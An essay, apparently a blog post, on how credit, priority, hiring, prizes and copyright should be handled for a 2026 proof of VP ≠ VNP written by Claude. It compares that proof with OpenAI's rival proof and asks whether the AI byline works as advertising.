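| 23 November, 5:30 p.m. | OpenAI published 30 pages with the bound 2^(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |

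Mathematicians usually date a result from when its proof becomes public, because nobody else can check it before then. By that rule Anthropic was first. OpenAI gave no evidence for its earlier date, and in its README it leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

OpenAI could have established the date without revealing the proof. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can turn back into the file. If OpenAI had posted the hash of its paper on 6 November, readers could now confirm that the paper existed by that date.

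A lead of a few hours shouldn't decide much, though. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved the same theorem about computer memory. Complexity theorists named it after both, and they shared the Gödel Prize in 1995. Under the same custom, both companies would get credit for VP ≠ VNP, and Anthropic would get credit for the stronger bound. With the hidden constants set to 1, Anthropic's bound for a matrix with about a million rows is about 4,000 times as large as OpenAI's.

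Sharing the credit assumes that neither company used the other's proof. For human mathematicians, the timing alone would show this, because nobody could absorb a 70-page paper and write another in one afternoon. The timing is weaker evidence when AI writes the proofs. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's 440,000 lines would take about nine hours at that rate, and a company could presumably go faster by running more copies of its model. OpenAI's weaker bound is better evidence of independence, since a company that had copied Anthropic's proof would have had little reason to publish a worse result.

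One company can also learn from another's proof without seeing it. In September OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had also made progress on the subject. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Such a rumour, though it contains no mathematics, is a good reason to use a lot of computing power on a problem that might otherwise look hopeless.

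According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company then offered to release its result at the same time as the other team's and to recognise their priority. It denied having seen their work before they published it. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of OpenAI's products had helped to improve its models, but couldn't rule it out. Nobody appears to have raised a similar concern about VP ≠ VNP. There is also no report that the two companies discussed a joint release, which would have made it much less important who was first.

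### The people whose ideas Claude used

The paper has more than a hundred references, according to 凤凰网. The oldest is a 1918 paper by Hardy and Ramanujan, and one of the newest is a manuscript by OpenAI. Anthropic's proof may therefore draw on its competitor's work, although authors also cite papers just for background.

Claude's proof relies on a variant of the theory of the asymptotic spectrum, according to Computational Complexity. Volker Strassen developed that theory in the 1980s to study how fast matrices can be multiplied. The proof owes much more to his work than to most of the paper's hundred references, so the long bibliography is a poor guide to who deserves credit. A debt this large is usually explained in the introduction. Since no human found the proof, Strassen may have a better claim to its ideas than any person who worked on the paper.

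The references also include work that didn't succeed. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed Geometric Complexity Theory in 2001, and other mathematicians later proved that the method they first hoped to use can't give a strong enough bound. People rarely become famous for ruling out an approach, but their work saves other researchers from trying it.

Mathematical societies can help direct credit to earlier researchers. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society named Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng as the mathematicians who had suggested a strategy close to OpenAI's. It also acknowledged that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved". A similar statement about VP ≠ VNP would be useful, particularly if a specialist in algebraic complexity wrote it.

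### Who gets hired

Four days before the release, Fortnow (2026) asked in *How Will We Judge?* how departments can tell what role a candidate played in an AI-assisted paper, and whether they will end up rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models.

The usual evidence about candidates doesn't help committees much. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. AI disclosures are informative now, but Fortnow expects candidates to word them carefully, or even mislead, once committees start to rely on them. Recommenders tend to be as positive as they can without lying, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated. An AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their own research, though Fortnow suspects that computer science departments would be uncomfortable using one.

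Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who propose two changes to hiring:

1. Consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, along with any number of earlier ones.
2. Test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand these works, for example with a "chalk talk", in which they explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

Suppose two people apply for the same job. Priya published six papers on arithmetic circuits before July 2026, and Claude's theorem has superseded some of them. Sam has posted 20 AI-written papers since then. Priya can submit all six papers, while Sam has to pick three and explain them at the blackboard. If Sam explains them well, the committee has learned something valuable about Sam, even if every idea in the papers came from a model. The committee doesn't have to find out who thought of what, which it probably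 couldn't do anyway.

The limit will be hardest on new researchers. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2026 has no earlier papers, so a committee that follows the guidelines will consider at most three of the student's works. That may be good if it discourages students from splitting one result into several papers, a habit that Fortnow says predates AI.

Claude's byline suits this system and protects human credit in one respect, because nobody can put the VP ≠ VNP paper on a CV. If Anthropic had named five employees who only improved the presentation, all five could claim credit for the most important complexity result of the year so far, and Priya would have to compete with them.

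Most of the damage to Priya's prospects comes from the proof. Priya's partial results became less important on 23 November, and would have done so even if the byline had listed Anthropic or no one. The byline may also devalue human credit by treating a commercial product as a mathematician's equal.

A bigger problem is that few people can follow Anthropic's example without hurting their careers. Its staff have jobs whether or not they sign the paper. A student who gave a model sole credit for a proof would have one fewer paper to show a committee, so students have a strong incentive to sign. The faculty's second guideline deals with this better than a rule about bylines could, because it works even if candidates exaggerate what they did.

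### Could Claude win a prize?

There is no bounty on VP ≠ VNP. The best-known prizes for solving particular problems are the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes, worth $1 million each, which cover P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. Under Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after three conditions hold:

1. A qualifying outlet has published it.
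2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

These rules date from 2018. An AI byline could make the first condition hard to meet, because many journals don't accept AI authors. The second condition means nobody could win the Riemann hypothesis prize before December 2028, even if a journal published the proof this month.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that it had written the rules when computers and formal proof checking were far less developed. But it stood by the principles behind them, which it described as correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A Lean proof can satisfy the first without the second. The statement doesn't address whether an AI system, or the company that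 owns it, could receive a prize. According to a BBC report relayed in 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), the organisers are unsure who should get the money for the Riemann hypothesis.

The institute has some freedom to decide who receives a prize. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a rule that lets it recognise earlier work, and even include the earlier author in the award, if a solution depends crucially on that work. Assuming the institute can't give the Navier–Stokes prize to an AI, theHigherGeometer imagines it going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Axios reports that OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize, which would make such an outcome less awkward.

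Grigori Perelman turned down the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did.

The same rule could one day apply to Claude. Suppose a mathematician proves P ≠ NP with a method that depends crucially on the VP ≠ VNP paper. Because Claude wrote that paper, the institute would have to decide whether any share of the prize for that work should go to Anthropic, Strassen or nobody. It could avoid the problem by mentioning the paper in the prize citation and giving the mathematician all the money.

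The Gödel Prize for outstanding papers would be the natural award for VP ≠ VNP, but it is for papers in refereed journals. Committees could also reward the people who built the model. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A similar prize for Claude's builders would be for inventing the system, so nobody would have to claim that they had proved Valiant's conjecture.

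### Who owns the text?

Nobody can own the theorem. Copyright in the United States covers how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may use Claude's argument in their own words. It is harder to say whether anyone owns the 70 pages of text.

The leading American copyright case also involved a work credited solely to an AI. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in an image and named a program called the Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 that a work qualifies for copyright only if a human being created it in the first place. The court pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for human authors. For instance, protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a surviving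 spouse or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Thaler also argued that the law already allows nonhuman authors, because a company counts as the author of what its employees write for it. The court replied that this rule requires a person to have created the work in the first place. Anthropic therefore couldn't gain the copyright simply by treating Claude as an employee.

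The court left open how much a person has to contribute when they work with AI. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result. People can still own what they add, such as creative changes to the text or a creative arrangement of it. The office had earlier refused to register a picture Jason Allen generated with AI, using at least 624 prompts, unless he gave up any claim to the parts the AI had made. Allen sued in 2024.

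If Anthropic's README is accurate, most of the VP ≠ VNP paper probably has no copyright in the United States, because Claude wrote it. The researchers who improved the presentation may have created some protected passages, but readers can't tell which. British law, by contrast, has treated the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work as its author since 1988, though the government has considered dropping that rule.

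The press accounts of the release don't mention a licence. A licence normally gives people permission to copy or adapt a work, often on the condition that they credit the author. It has little force where there is no copyright, because nobody needs permission. Licensing matters more for the 73,000 lines of Lean than for the paper, since others may want to use the code in their own projects. A clear licence would still reassure users abroad.

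Mathematicians will expect credit to be given even if the law doesn't require it. A student who posted Claude's 70-page paper under their own name might not infringe copyright, but they would be committing plagiarism, and their university could punish them for it.

### Is the byline an advertisement?

One objection to the byline is that "Claude" is a brand. Every paper that cites the theorem by its author will repeat the name of Anthropic's main product, perhaps for decades, and Anthropic pays nothing for it. AGMAI's request that companies not use mathematical results as marketing would apply here. The obvious reply is that Claude did the work, so an accurate byline has to name it.

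We can partly test these explanations by checking who is named as author of Anthropic's less famous results. If Anthropic mainly wanted accuracy, it would name the model wherever the model had done the work, whereas publicity would be a reason to do so only for results that attract attention.

For comparison, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The page names 15 people at the top, but not Claude.

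| Result | Fame | Who did the work | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the zeta function's zeros, August | High | Claude, with encouragement | Claude |
| Formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, September | High | Claude, in a project that Tianyi Peng set up | Claude |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | High among computer scientists | Claude | Claude |
| Security proofs for 123 libraries, October | Low | Claude wrote the proofs; people ran the project | 15 people |
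| Riemann hypothesis, November | Very high | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | High among computer scientists | Claude | Claude |

The report on the security proofs, the least famous result, doesn't list Claude among its 15 authors, but its introduction credits the proofs to Claude. The report describes a project that those 15 people presumably planned and wrote up, and scientists don't list a microscope as an author when they describe what they saw through it. The proofs themselves are closer to the VP ≠ VNP paper than the report is, so the missing name supports the critics less than it first seems to.

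The credit for the Riemann hypothesis proof is harder to explain as advertising. The problem was by far the most famous of the six, so a company seeking publicity for Claude would have wanted to name Claude as the author. Instead, Alpöge, who had done much of the work, announced the proof under his own name. This fits the accuracy explanation better, although Anthropic still got plenty of publicity from the proof.

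Others describe the work much as Anthropic does. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which was not a promotional article, described the August paper as "written by an unreleased research version" of Claude. Anthropic was also open about Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, which an advertiser might have left out.

Six results are too few to settle the matter, and none of them is a minor theorem that Claude proved by itself and Anthropic published under Claude's name. That would be the most useful case. Because Anthropic would have little publicity to gain from it, the accuracy explanation would look much stronger. Companies seldom announce minor theorems, so outsiders may have to wait for one.

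The two motives are also compatible, since a byline can be both accurate and good for business. Huanyi Zhou's careful disclosure is likewise free publicity for GPT-6.2. Anthropic could replace the bare brand name with something like "an internal Claude research model, November 2026", which would be more useful to readers. It would also make the advertising charge less plausible, because customers would be less likely to remember it.
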